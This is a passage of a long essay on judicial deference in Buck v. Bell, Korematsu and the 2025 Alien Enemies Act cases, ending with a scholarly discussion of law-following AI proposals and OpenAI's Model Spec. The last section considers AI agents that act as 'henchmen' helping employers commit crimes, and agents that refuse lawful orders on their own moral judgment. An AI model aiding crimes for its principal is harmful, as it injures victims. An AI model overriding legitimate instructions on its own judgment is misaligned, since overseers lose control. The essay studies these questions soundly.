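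Southwick's method prevents a president from acquiring wartime powers just by using the right word. It would not have exposed DeWitt's errors, which were mostly factual. If Roosevelt had put the signalling claims into a proclamation under the act, a judge using this method would have had to accept them, whatever the FBI knew. The same concern applies to the 2025 proclamation, whose factual basis the administration's own intelligence agencies rejected, according to the law professor Vladeck. But the government also gave the court an FBI assessment, made with medium confidence, that some Venezuelan officials would use gang members to attack the regime's critics in the United States.

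In a long dissent, Judge Andrew Oldham argued that a president's declaration of an invasion was conclusive, and that separating facts from labels treated the president like a plaintiff in a contract dispute. He relied on *Ludecke* and on *Martin v. Mott* (1827), in which the Court held that only the president could decide whether the danger of invasion justified calling out the militia. His best argument was that no judge had received an intelligence briefing on the gang, so a court that overruled the president would be guessing.

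Justice Jackson made nearly the same point about judges' ignorance in his *Korematsu* dissent. But the archives show that the information the government withheld in 1944 supported the people it had confined, so its secrecy was a reason to doubt its claims as well as to trust them. Oldham would still let judges enforce due process and stop a president from using the act to deport toddlers, since it covers only people aged fourteen or over.

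Southwick and Oldham formed the majority on the question of notice. The government had lengthened its notice from one day to seven while the case was pending, and Southwick compared this with the ten days that immigration law allows before an ordinary removal hearing. The detainees wanted thirty days, the period used in the Second World War, but Southwick replied that communications and the supply of lawyers had changed since the 1940s. Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez, who agreed with Southwick about the invasion, would have required at least twenty-one days. She cited evidence, which the government had not rebutted, that one lawyer had waited more than a week for a video call with a client and that the detainees had no computers on which to write a petition.

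### The full court's dismissal

On September 30, 2025, four weeks after Southwick's ruling, the Fifth Circuit vacated it and agreed to rehear the case before all its judges. Southwick objected that the parties needed answers "that only the Supreme Court can give" (*W.M.M. v. Trump*, Fifth Circuit).

The full court gave none. After the argument, the judges learned that the government had deported all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, dismissed the appeal as moot on August 13, 2026, because an order against removal under the act could no longer help the detainees. No court had certified a class, so the appeal could not continue on anyone else's behalf.

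Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but wanted to rule for the president anyway. He argued that because judges do not ask whether a war declared by Congress is real, they should give the same respect to a president's proclamation of an invasion under the same statute. But a declaration of war is a formal act that a judge can verify without judging any facts, while "invasion" describes events. Ho relied heavily on *Ludecke*, and no judge cited *Korematsu* that day.

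The Japanese American Citizens League and more than sixty other organizations had filed a brief urging the court to remember the incarceration and to review the president's claims. After the dismissal, one of the lawyers' groups behind the brief said that *Korematsu* shows what happens when judges do not hold the government to its burden of proof. But a case that every judge condemns is of limited use in argument, because the other side can condemn it too and rely on *Ludecke*, which remains good law.

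Vladeck considers the litigation a practical defeat for the administration. As far as anyone knew in August 2026, it had removed nobody under the act since March 15, 2025, and he largely credits the Supreme Court's insistence on notice. He also points out that the government avoided a binding precedent that the proclamation was unlawful. It asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case rather than going straight to the Supreme Court, and then deported the plaintiffs by other means. This president or a later one could therefore try the same theory again.

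The Supreme Court may soon have to say more about proclaimed invasions. According to Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border*, it has agreed to review a different proclamation, in which Trump declared an invasion at the border and restricted entry. The question is whether that proclamation lets the administration quickly deport people who arrive there and stop them from seeking asylum. The justices could decide the case on the immigration statutes alone, without ruling on whether there is an invasion or who has the authority to decide that.

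## The dispute over whether deference was to blame

Hardly anyone now defends the results in *Buck* and *Korematsu*, but critics disagree about what went wrong. The judges may have deferred too much. They may have shared the prejudices behind the measures, in which case they could have reached the same results without deferring. They may have decided reasonably on false facts. Or the fault may lie with a political system that gave the people harmed almost no votes. These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. For example, a stricter legal test would do more to restrain a judge who defers out of habit than one who believes in eugenics.

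### Rostow and Berns on what the judges endorsed

Eugene Rostow, a Yale law professor, published the first thorough attack on the wartime rulings six months after *Korematsu*. In *The Japanese American Cases*, Rostow (1945) called the treatment of Japanese Americans "hasty, unnecessary and mistaken". He accepted that the government must have the power to fight a war successfully, but he complained that the justices had never made it prove that the removal served that purpose, and he doubted that the government could have proved it. According to van Harmelen and Robinson's *Eugene Rostow articles*, Congress and historians drew on his work during the campaign for redress.

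Rostow wrote nearly forty years before researchers found the evidence the government had withheld, so the public record was already enough to show how weak the government's case was. Judges also had a precedent for demanding proof. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court had rejected a Texas governor's claim that he needed martial law to control oil production, and Murphy cited it in his *Korematsu* dissent.

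In *Korematsu*, Justice Black's majority opinion stated a stricter test than Justice Murphy's dissent, but only Murphy used his test to examine General DeWitt's reasons for the exclusion order. "Too much deference" therefore does not mean that the justices chose too lenient a test.

Vladeck reads Jackson's dissent as making another complaint, that the justices went out of their way to fit the policy to the Constitution. In December 2025, Vladeck argued that the rule of law suffers more when lawyers and judges invent a legal rationale for an emergency measure than when officials act without one. The people held in the camps might have considered their detention the greater harm.

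The political scientist Walter Berns wrote in 1953 that Holmes's opinion in *Buck* had given the sterilization movement a constitutional blessing and a battle cry. Deference did not require either. A judge who followed Thayer could have upheld Virginia's Act in a one-page opinion, warned that the legislature might be badly wrong, and told voters that the responsibility was theirs. Holmes instead argued that the Act was right. His letters show that he believed this, and eugenicists later cited him.

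### What the judges believed

The Court that decided *Buck* did not generally defer to legislatures. In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), it voted five to three to strike down a minimum wage that Congress had authorized for women in Washington, D.C. One of the challengers was Willie Lyons, a hotel lift operator who had lost her job because the hotel would not pay the higher wage. Justice George Sutherland wrote that freedom of contract was the general rule and that only exceptional circumstances could justify restricting it.

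Four members of that majority were still on the Court in 1927. Butler dissented in *Buck*, but Sutherland, Willis Van Devanter and James McReynolds joined Holmes's opinion. These three had protected a woman's freedom to accept low pay but not Carrie Buck's ability to have children. McReynolds's vote is especially hard to explain because he had written for the Court in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923) that liberty includes the right "to marry, establish a home and bring up children".

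Deference explains those three votes poorly, but it explains the other five in the majority better. Holmes had dissented in *Adkins*, writing that the test of a law was not "whether we believe the law to be for the public good". Taft and Edward Sanford had also dissented. Brandeis, who took no part in *Adkins*, and Stone, who joined the Court in 1925, usually deferred on economic laws. Those five votes were enough to decide *Buck*, so Virginia would have won without selective deference, which only widened the margin.

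There is good evidence that Holmes shared the eugenicists' beliefs, and a little evidence that Taft did, since he wrote the foreword to a popular 1915 health manual that had a section on eugenics. The other justices left no explanation of their votes in *Buck*. In the state courts, sharing those beliefs did not settle the outcome. Justice Garrison of New Jersey called the purpose of his state's sterilization law worthy but struck the law down. A judge who approves of a law's goal can still object to its means, provided he thinks that checking the means is part of his job.

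The evidence about prejudice in *Korematsu* is mixed. Black defended the ruling in a 1967 interview, partly by saying that people of Japanese descent "all look alike" to others. But in April 1944, all six justices who later upheld Korematsu's conviction, including Black, voted to strike down the whites-only Democratic primary in Texas. Roberts, the only dissenter in that case, sided with Korematsu eight months later. In June 1943, a week before upholding the curfew, the Court also ruled that schools could not force the children of Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag.

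These justices were willing to overrule states and school boards on behalf of unpopular minorities, but much less willing to overrule the national government. A paper by Brent Skorup of the libertarian Cato Institute, described in Legal History Blog's *Skorup on the Supreme Court's Korematsu Era* (2026), groups *Korematsu* with rulings from 1942 to 1948 that upheld broad federal powers over farming, prices, broadcasting and military trials. Most of those cases had nothing to do with race, which suggests that deference to Washington explains more in *Korematsu* than in *Buck*. But this pattern does not rule out prejudice. The army never removed German American citizens en masse, so nobody knows whether the justices would have accepted similar claims about them.

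### How much false facts explain

*Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* (Yamamoto and Oyama, 2019) argues that *Korematsu* rested on falsified claims of group disloyalty. Knowing the truth might well have changed the Court's decision. At the justices' private conference in October 1944, Douglas voted with the eventual dissenters, so the count was five to four to uphold the conviction before he changed sides. If he had held firm, one more vote would have reversed it. But three justices dissented without seeing the withheld evidence, so the false claims cannot fully excuse the six who upheld the conviction.

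In *Buck*, nobody had to hide evidence, because Whitehead never presented the published doubts about the theory at trial. Frank Osborn won his case in New York, where the judge heard expert witnesses, which suggests that a real contest could have changed the outcome in *Buck*.

A better record would have answered only part of Holmes's reasoning, though. He had written that if the grounds for sterilization existed, they justified the result, so a woman who did carry a hereditary condition would still have lost. False evidence also cannot be neatly separated from deference, because it does the most damage when a judge has decided not to test it.

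### Ely's case for protecting people without votes

Thayer expected voters to correct bad laws, and the legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory of judicial review around the cases in which they can't. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he developed the *Carolene Products* footnote into a general account of when judges should intervene. He compared judges to regulators who step into a market only when it malfunctions, and he did not want them to overrule legislatures merely because they preferred other values. In his account, politics malfunctions when those in power block the ways others could replace them, or when a majority keeps disadvantaging a minority out of prejudice.

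The law professor David Cole applies the idea to emergencies in *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003). He argues that courts are best suited to protect people who cannot protect themselves politically, including dissidents and noncitizens, but concedes that the Court does not always protect them.

Both cases fit Ely's description. Carrie Buck was too young to vote, and Virginia's 1902 constitution barred "idiots, insane persons and paupers" from voting at any age. Japanese immigrants could not become citizens. But people who could not vote did not always lose, since voters, governors and legislators in several states had rejected or repealed sterilization laws.

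Ely's theory also needs judges who can recognize prejudice, because they have to decide whether a law that burdens a minority reflects hostility or a good reason. In 1927 many educated people thought heredity was a good reason. Even Stone, who wrote the footnote, did not apply it in *Hirabayashi*. The theory is therefore least reliable when a prejudice is so widespread that judges mistake it for knowledge.

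### Waldron's conditions for trusting legislatures

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) makes the opposite case, that elected legislatures should have the last word on rights. He argues that giving that power to unelected judges denies citizens an equal say and often produces worse reasoning. Judges, he thinks, get distracted by precedents and the wording of old texts. He cites the British Parliament's 1960s debates on abortion, homosexuality and capital punishment as evidence that legislators can handle such questions seriously.

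His argument depends on four conditions:

- Democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote.
- Courts also work reasonably well and uphold the rule of law.
- Most people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- People who share that commitment still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are.

Waldron also distinguishes between losing a vote and being the target of a decision. Losing a vote on a law is not in itself tyranny. The danger comes when the people whose rights are at stake are also the ones who keep getting outvoted. Under the conditions he assumes, that should be rare, because people who care about rights do not divide simply according to their own interests.

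Virginia in 1924 did not meet Waldron's conditions. A poll tax and other rules kept most Black citizens and many poor white citizens from voting. The governor approved the sterilization Act on the same day as the Racial Integrity Act, which banned white people from marrying anyone the state did not class as white. Waldron's argument therefore does not commit him to defending deference in *Buck*. It has little bearing on *Korematsu*, since he confines it to statutes and accepts that courts may hold executive officials to the law.

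But Waldron denies that judges should automatically take over when his conditions fail. If judges are as prejudiced as legislators, he writes, the case may be "hopeless". He also reports a worry that legislators behave less responsibly when they expect courts to fix their mistakes, though he does not claim to know how far this is true.

Before *Buck*, lower courts had struck down most of the sterilization laws they reviewed, sometimes while praising the goal, so the case was less hopeless than the eight-to-one vote makes it look.

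### Defences of deference in an emergency

William Rehnquist, then chief justice, partly defended the wartime rulings in *All the Laws but One* (1998). He stressed that Japanese immigrants were enemy aliens, whom federal law had long allowed a president to detain in a declared war. He thought the army had shown too little to justify treating American citizens the same way, so his defence does not cover Fred Korematsu, who was a citizen. Rehnquist considered it neither likely nor desirable that civil liberty would be as well protected in war as in peace, though he hoped judges would examine claims of necessity more carefully.

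*Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* traces the practice Rehnquist described from Lincoln's blockade to the Covid-19 pandemic, and concludes that the constitution has in practice meant something different in emergencies. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend this in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), arguing that judges should uphold an emergency measure if it has any rational basis.

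*Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times*, Lawson's admiring review, sets out Posner and Vermeule's argument, which begins with a trade-off between security and liberty. Both are valuable, and sometimes a government can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. In an emergency, a judge who wrongly blocks a security measure may do far more harm than in normal times. Officials also know more about the threat than judges do, and because each emergency is different, precedents give judges little help. Posner and Vermeule write that judges who believe they have guessed better than the government "may guess worse instead". They accept that deference will allow some abuses, but think the gains can be worth it.

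Posner and Vermeule also dispute the usual reasons for expecting governments to do worse in a crisis. One is panic. Another is a ratchet, in which each emergency leaves the executive with powers it never gives back. In *Accommodating emergencies*, they object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets these powers grow but keeps them from shrinking. They add that fear can make people think more carefully, and that a panicked public might demand too much liberty as well as too little. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule (2005) argue against Ely that politics is no more likely to fail minorities in an emergency than at other times, and that courts are worse placed to correct such failures during an emergency.

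The removal of Japanese Americans is a good test of that last claim. *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that a West Coast coalition had wanted to exclude people of Japanese descent long before the war but could not win mainstream support until Pearl Harbor. If this is right, the emergency did more than continue an old prejudice, because it let the coalition get what ordinary politics had refused it.

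The American Conservative, reviewing Posner and Vermeule's argument in light of the incarceration, points to another weakness, which is that the argument assumes presidents will not lie for political advantage. Posner and Vermeule could answer that judges are bad at catching such lies, but a judge can make a lie harder to tell without catching it. If a trial court had required DeWitt to defend his report under oath, the government would have had to produce evidence for the report's claims or abandon them.

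Lawson's own account of deference suggests a more workable rule. He separates deference that the law commands from deference that treats someone else's opinion as evidence. The weight an opinion deserves as evidence depends on the person's training, methods and past record. Murphy made roughly this distinction in 1944, when he gave more weight to DeWitt's military judgments than to DeWitt's claims about culture.

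Posner and Vermeule's argument about harmful mistakes is somewhat persuasive for the spring of 1942, when Japan was still advancing, but much less so for December 1944, when the removals were long over.

The judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, argues more broadly that officials have more often underestimated dangers than exaggerated them, and cites Pearl Harbor among his examples. Tushnet (2003), in *Defending Korematsu?*, replies that few of these misjudgments had anything to do with civil liberties at home. Tushnet's own defence of *Korematsu* is deliberately ironic. He thinks that societies learn from such episodes, so that each war brings somewhat milder violations than the last. In 2025 the Supreme Court insisted on notice before removal under the Alien Enemies Act, which is some evidence for this view, but the removals earlier that year are evidence against it.

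### What happens to rights cases in wartime

Arguments about courts in wartime usually rely on a few famous cases. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) tried to test the pattern on the full range of cases. They collected 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the Supreme Court heard between its 1941 and 2001 terms, and recorded whether the person claiming a right had won.

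They defined a crisis in several ways: a war alone, a war or another major conflict such as the Cuban missile crisis, and an international event that raised the president's approval rating by at least ten points. About 32% of the cases fell within a crisis under at least one definition. They dated each case by its oral argument, because the justices vote within days of it. They also adjusted for differences in the kinds of cases, the Court's political makeup and the lower courts' rulings, since a wartime government may bring more extreme prosecutions.

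Epstein and colleagues found that the justices were substantially more likely to rule against rights during crises, but only in cases unrelated to the war. They found no evidence that wartime changed the outcome of cases that arose from a war, such as disputes over the draft or relocation.

They suggest that in war-related cases the justices check whether the elected branches authorized the measure instead of weighing liberty against security. The Korematsu and Endo rulings of December 18, 1944, fit this well, since Congress had backed the orders Korematsu broke but nobody had clearly authorized Endo's detention.

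The finding about war-related cases is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only 134 cases, of which the Court heard 62 during a war and 72 in peacetime. If rights claims succeeded about half the time, a simple comparison of groups that small would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so it could miss a fairly large wartime effect.

Tushnet, commenting on an earlier draft with different figures, objected that counting cases equally gives *Korematsu* no more weight than a ruling for a few people convicted of antiwar statements. He also pointed out that governments never try some of the worst measures in peacetime, so there is nothing to compare them with. Both objections also apply to the published version, which is good evidence that war affects judges but cannot show whether *Korematsu* was typical of the cases that matter most.

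### When refusing to defer did harm

The best-known American example of harm from judicial review is *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857). Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live in places where slavery was illegal, including territory where Congress had banned it. The Supreme Court ruled against him, seven to two. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Black Americans could not be citizens of the United States and that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of the territories.

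In Dred Scott v. Sandford, deference to Congress would have preserved its power to ban slavery in the territories, but it might not have freed Scott. Justice Samuel Nelson, who wanted to avoid the larger questions, would have kept him enslaved by deferring to Missouri's highest court, which had already ruled against him. An argument for judicial deference therefore has to specify which institution judges should defer to.

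*Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) is a closer parallel to *Buck*, because the people it harmed were also unable to vote. In 1916 Congress banned the interstate shipment of goods from factories that employed children under fourteen or worked those under sixteen more than eight hours a day. Roland Dagenhart, who worked in a North Carolina cotton mill with two of his sons, sued to stop the law. The justices ruled five to four, with Holmes dissenting, that factory conditions were a matter for the states, and struck the law down.

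Congress tried again with a tax on child labour, which the Court struck down in 1922. A lasting federal limit came only in 1938, twenty-two years after the first law. Judges had blocked an elected legislature's attempts to protect children like Reuben, one of the sons, who told a reporter in 1924 that he weighed 105 pounds and had no education.

Such rulings were common. Between 1880 and 1935, state and federal courts struck down about 170 labour laws, according to the count Waldron cites. Requiring judges simply to defer less would have given more power to the courts that decided *Adkins* and *Hammer*, and they might not have used it to protect Carrie Buck.

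### A simple model of judicial errors

A small calculation can show how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a share *p* of the laws that people challenge in court are unjust. Judges strike down a share *t* of the unjust laws and a share *f* of the just ones. Leaving an unjust law standing costs *U*, and striking down a just law costs *J*. Compared with a system in which judges always defer, review prevents harm worth *ptU* for each challenged law and causes harm worth (1 − *p*)*fJ*. Review is therefore better when

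*ptU* > (1 − *p*)*fJ*.

If 5% of challenged laws are unjust, and judges strike down 30% of the unjust laws and 10% of the just ones, then for every 100 challenged laws they strike down an average of 1.5 unjust laws and 9.5 just ones. Review would then be worthwhile only if an unjust law did more than about 6.3 times (9.5 / 1.5) as much harm as the loss of a just one. Although these judges are three times as likely to strike down an unjust law as a just one, about 86% of the laws they strike down are just, because just laws are so much more common.

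Now suppose that judges share the prejudice behind the unjust laws, so that *t* falls while everything else stays the same.

| Share of unjust laws struck down (*t*) | How many times larger *U* must be than *J* |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.3 |
| 0.20 | 9.5 |
| 0.10 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 38 |
| 0 | Review never helps |

At *t* = 0.10, judges strike down just and unjust laws at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. Below 0.10, they are more likely to strike down a just law than an unjust one. A court that strikes down minimum wage and child labour laws but upholds sterilization laws could be below 0.10.

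Ely in effect argues that *p* is much higher when a law targets people whom politics has shut out. If 30% of such laws are unjust and judges still catch 30% of them, review is worthwhile even when *U* is only 0.8 times *J*. If judges share the prejudice against these people and *t* is 0.05, *U* must be 4.7 times *J* for review to be worthwhile. Targeting review at such laws therefore helps a great deal, and still helps somewhat when judges are biased. Posner and Vermeule argue that in an emergency *J* rises and judges become less accurate. False evidence lowers *t*, but a judge who insists on testing the evidence can raise it again.

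The harm done by each kind of error is as uncertain as its frequency. A legislature can repeal an unjust law that judges have upheld, but it often cannot re-enact a just law that they have struck down, which is Thayer's best reason for caution. Yet repealing a sterilization law did not help the people already sterilized under it. The calculation also treats each case separately, whereas a Supreme Court ruling binds other courts. After *Buck*, a lower-court judge who wanted to strike down a sterilization law had to find a reason that the ruling did not apply.

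Hutchinson (2009), a legal scholar replying to Waldron and to one of Waldron's critics, would object to this exercise because he doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for calling one decision about rights correct and another mistaken. Without such grounds, nobody can measure *p*, *t* or *f*. His doubt seems excessive for *Buck* and *Korematsu* today, but it would have been useful in the 1920s. A well-read American estimating the numbers then might have counted Virginia's Act as a just law and every ruling that struck down a sterilization law as a mistake, under *f*. Iowa's attorney general had made much the same complaint about courts in 1916.

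## Proposals that AI follow enacted law, and how models treat unjust rules

In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed law-following AI as a way to restrain the people AI agents work for. The agents they envision could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Most people would use them for ordinary work, but some would use them to extort money or break into a rival's network. An agent that was merely loyal would help with these crimes whenever its employer stood to gain more than he risked. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen".

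O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to the "bad man" in an essay Holmes wrote in 1897, thirty years before *Buck*. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about the penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view". Someone who takes this view treats a legal rule as a standard for his own conduct, though he need not think the rule morally right. Designers can build an agent to act this way whether or not it has anything like a mind.

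Human employees already work under a similar constraint. American law does not require them to carry out an employer's unlawful orders, and those who do are personally liable. An AI agent has no savings to lose and cannot go to prison, and the law does not yet treat it as capable of having duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights, and requiring developers to build agents that fulfill those duties.

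A developer could instead restrain an agent with moral principles it chooses itself. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law for its legitimacy, agreed sources and precision, and because courts can settle disputes. They argue that law is legitimate partly because several bodies chosen by different electorates must approve a new American law.

Virginia's sterilization Act did well by most of these measures. An elected legislature passed it with two votes against, anyone could look up the text, its procedure was exact, and the Supreme Court settled the dispute over it. Clear sources and final rulings make a law easier to follow whether or not it is just. The Act's legitimacy was weaker because so many Virginians could not vote, but courts of the time still treated the state's laws as fully binding.

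### Which laws, and how strictly

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to obey some laws, but not all of them. They think it is far more important for an agent to refrain from murder, and to respect the Constitution when it acts for the government, than to refrain from jaywalking. They would start with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and with basic tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. They leave the full list for later research.

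They also doubt that an agent should never do anything it thinks might be illegal. It is often hard to predict how a law will apply, and legislators do not expect perfect compliance with everything they pass. Some disobedience is probably necessary for a legal system to develop. Fred Korematsu's case is an example, because the courts could review the exclusion order only after someone had broken it or sued.

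These qualifications make the proposal more humane, but they also reintroduce some of the discretion that law was supposed to remove, because someone has to decide which laws are important enough to bind an agent. That person could exempt petty rules and still include a gravely unjust one. The statute that made Korematsu's presence in San Leandro a crime was a wartime security measure, and few officials in 1942 would have exempted it.

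An agent also needs a way to work out what the law is. If it relies on its own reading of the legal texts, it may reach a strange conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that the agent predict what a court would decide, which leaves the authority to interpret the law with a human institution. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so that an agent does not conclude that an act is lawful because it could bribe the judge or hide the evidence. This method helps little with rules that bind the executive but are unlikely to reach a court.

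An AI agent that predicted court rulings in 1925 might well have declined to schedule sterilizations in Virginia. Strode, who drafted the Act, advised the hospitals to wait because courts had struck down similar laws. After the Supreme Court upheld the Act in Buck v. Bell on May 2, 1927, the same agent would have had no legal reason to decline.

O'Keefe and colleagues see a related danger, that one ruling by a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to panels of three randomly chosen trial judges. That would limit the influence of one eccentric judge, but it would not prevent an error that nearly all judges share, such as the one eight of nine justices made in *Buck*.

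### When the wrong is lawful

The case for law-following AI is strongest in government. Officials who want to abuse their power need other people to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have some right to refuse them. If a government replaced these people with AI systems that would carry out unlawful orders, an aspiring dictator would need far fewer willing accomplices.

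O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate a less dramatic abuse with a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor to stop the doses, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. Today he could sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have no remedy, because the agent is not a "person" he can sue, the state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine were also deceived. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want officials to test whether an agent follows the law before giving it such a job.

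Parts of the history behind *Buck* and *Korematsu* were abuses of this kind. Priddy sterilized women before any statute authorized it, and the War Relocation Authority had no legal power to keep holding Mitsuye Endo. A law-following agent might have refused to process the paperwork in either case, though this is less certain in Endo's because the agency had published regulations that appeared to allow the detention.

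An agent whose only limit is illegality would not have helped Carrie Buck in October 1927. A statute, an order from the Colony's board and a Supreme Court judgment all authorized her sterilization. The law allowed Bell to perform the operation but did not require him to, and such an agent will carry out an order the law permits. The exclusion of Japanese Americans was a harder case until December 1944, because an agent could have predicted that the courts would strike it down, although that prediction would have gone against the unanimous ruling in *Hirabayashi*.

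O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that law-following agents "would not be angels", because many immoral acts are legal, often rightly so, and the law sometimes compels immoral ones. Their example is a taxpayer who must help fund a government programme that the taxpayer thinks immoral. This is a mild case, since paying tax towards an operation is very different from performing it. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law should be an agent's only constraint, so a developer could add a moral limit without abandoning their proposal. But they do not work out what the agent should do when that limit conflicts with a legal duty.

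They also leave open whether an AI agent in the executive branch must accept the president's interpretation of the law, a question that would have been pressing in 1942. The president can normally bind the executive branch to an interpretation. If that includes AI agents, a president could make them treat many unlawful orders as lawful. If it does not, the agents would have a power of refusal somewhat like a judge's and would use it before any judge had heard the case.

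### Legal alignment and unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues, who include Cullen O'Keefe, address the problem of unjust law more directly. Part of the legal alignment programme they survey is to have AI systems comply with legal rules as if the systems were human, even where those rules do not yet apply to machines. The survey also considers whether methods of legal interpretation could help AI systems apply vague instructions, and whether an AI assistant should owe its user the kind of loyalty that a trustee owes a beneficiary.

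Kolt and colleagues ask whether AI should follow even laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and answer that a robustly aligned AI "will not comply with such laws". They are less sure about laws that are not openly immoral but deepen existing inequality. Their examples include a tax that harms most of the population but that nobody has challenged in court, and a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to get it repealed, the situation Ely thought justified judicial review. They do not say what an AI should do in either case.

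They are reluctant because letting AI systems choose which laws to follow is dangerous. If different systems chose differently, nobody could be sure which rules applied to whom. Laws would no longer bind everyone equally, and the rule of law could erode over time. Kolt and colleagues note that prosecutors who decline to bring charges and judges who review statutes raise the same concern. But those officials work within institutions that can discipline or overrule them, and a widely used AI would make its choice in millions of conversations at once.

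AI systems that never resist the law also pose a danger. Kolt and colleagues cite civil disobedience as an example of lawbreaking that can be morally desirable, and they warn that systems that never contest an entrenched reading of the law could create even harder problems. Legislators write many rules expecting them to be only partly enforced. A self-driving car that always kept to the speed limit, for example, would do so even with a dying passenger on board.

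Kolt and colleagues place a moral limit on legal alignment by having AI refuse to comply with the worst laws, because nothing in enacted law itself directs an AI to disregard a valid statute that supports slavery. The concession is sensible, but it works best for injustices that people already recognize. Forced sterilization is not among their examples, and a developer who drew up a list of intolerable laws in 1927 would probably have left it out.

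DeWitt's exclusion orders are a better fit, because they explicitly applied to people of Japanese ancestry. An AI that refused to comply with racially discriminatory laws should have refused to help enforce these orders. But the *Korematsu* majority also condemned racial antagonism, and then accepted that military necessity explained the orders. A rule against complying with discriminatory laws would have helped in 1942 only if it also specified how the AI should treat a government's claim that it had no choice.

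It also matters whose law an AI follows. Kolt and colleagues write that this could depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, or where the people affected by its actions are. The choice could decide whether an American company's model helps a journalist in a dictatorship get around the censors. If the user's location determines which law applies, the model would follow that country's censorship laws.

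### Human rights law as a standard

Kolt and colleagues suggest aligning AI systems with the human rights in international law, even where a country's own law violates them, as one way to avoid both blind compliance and free choice. Developers would not have to invent their own list of intolerable laws, because governments have already negotiated these rights, and courts and treaty bodies have interpreted them.

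Current treaties would cover both cases fairly well. The UN's 2006 disability convention provides that disabled people keep their fertility on an equal basis with others. Its 1966 covenant on civil and political rights lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency, but not through measures that discriminate solely on the ground of race. Neither treaty existed when the Supreme Court decided Buck and Korematsu. International law was later shaped by wrongs of this period, so its fit with these cases is little evidence of how well it will cover future wrongs.

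Japan is a harder test of the proposal that AI follow enacted law. Its parliament passed the Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, the year the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to found a family. Japanese doctors continued to sterilize people without consent for decades. Officials had access to the Declaration but either did not think it applied or did not feel bound by it. An AI trained on the official understanding of the time might have made the same mistake, though one that took the Declaration's text seriously could have done better than the officials did.

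Human rights law also leaves a good deal to judgment. A state may limit most rights if it has a good enough reason and the limit is proportionate, so an AI applying human rights law would have to decide whether a particular law goes too far. It would be doing much the same job as a judge conducting judicial review. Thayer's clear-mistake rule would be one way to restrain the AI.

### The letter and the spirit

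An AI system might obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, as tax lawyers sometimes do. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to respect the spirit of the law too, by using accepted methods of legal reasoning and perhaps by adopting something like Hart's internal point of view. They note that professional rules already forbid lawyers from making frivolous claims and that courts avoid absurd readings of statutes.

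Reading a law's spirit often takes moral judgment, which the appeal to law was supposed to avoid. Virginia's Act let a board order sterilization only if it would promote the welfare of both the inmate and society. An agent might reason that a healthy young woman like Carrie Buck gains nothing from losing her ability to have children, and that she needed the operation to leave the Colony only because the state was confining her there. It could then cite the statute as grounds to refuse. Another agent might reason that legislators wanted to free beds and prevent "socially inadequate" children, and schedule the operation. Both would be following the spirit of the law, but they would disagree about what was good for Buck.

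One school of legal theory accepts this openly. Its best-known member, Ronald Dworkin, argued that judges should interpret the law in light of principles such as justice and fairness. Kolt and colleagues include his approach among those an AI might use, although they thought that systems could not yet do the required reasoning well. A defender of legal alignment can reply that interpretation at least narrows the disagreement, because a judge or an AI that relies on a statute's text and earlier cases has to give reasons that other people can check, not just state a preference. That is an advantage, but the judge or AI still has to make moral judgments, within limits set by the law.

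### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that build AI models already publish documents on how the models should behave, and these documents differ in how they treat law. The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets three goals for the company's models: to be useful to developers and users, to avoid causing serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. According to Kolt and colleagues, it also requires the models to comply with applicable laws.

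Holmes's bad man would understand the third goal as a reason to obey the law. The goal is reasonable for a business, but it has nothing to do with democratic legitimacy. It also gives the company more reason to worry about laws that someone will enforce against it than about laws that protect people who are unlikely to sue.

Under the *Model Spec*, a model resolves conflicts through a "chain of command". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, followed by instructions from the system, the developer and the user, and then default guidelines. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The people who write the root rules therefore make most of the moral choices. Those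 rules go beyond the law in places. The document says that nobody should use OpenAI's models to facilitate genocide, persecution or mass surveillance, and it classes these by the harm they do, regardless of what the law says.

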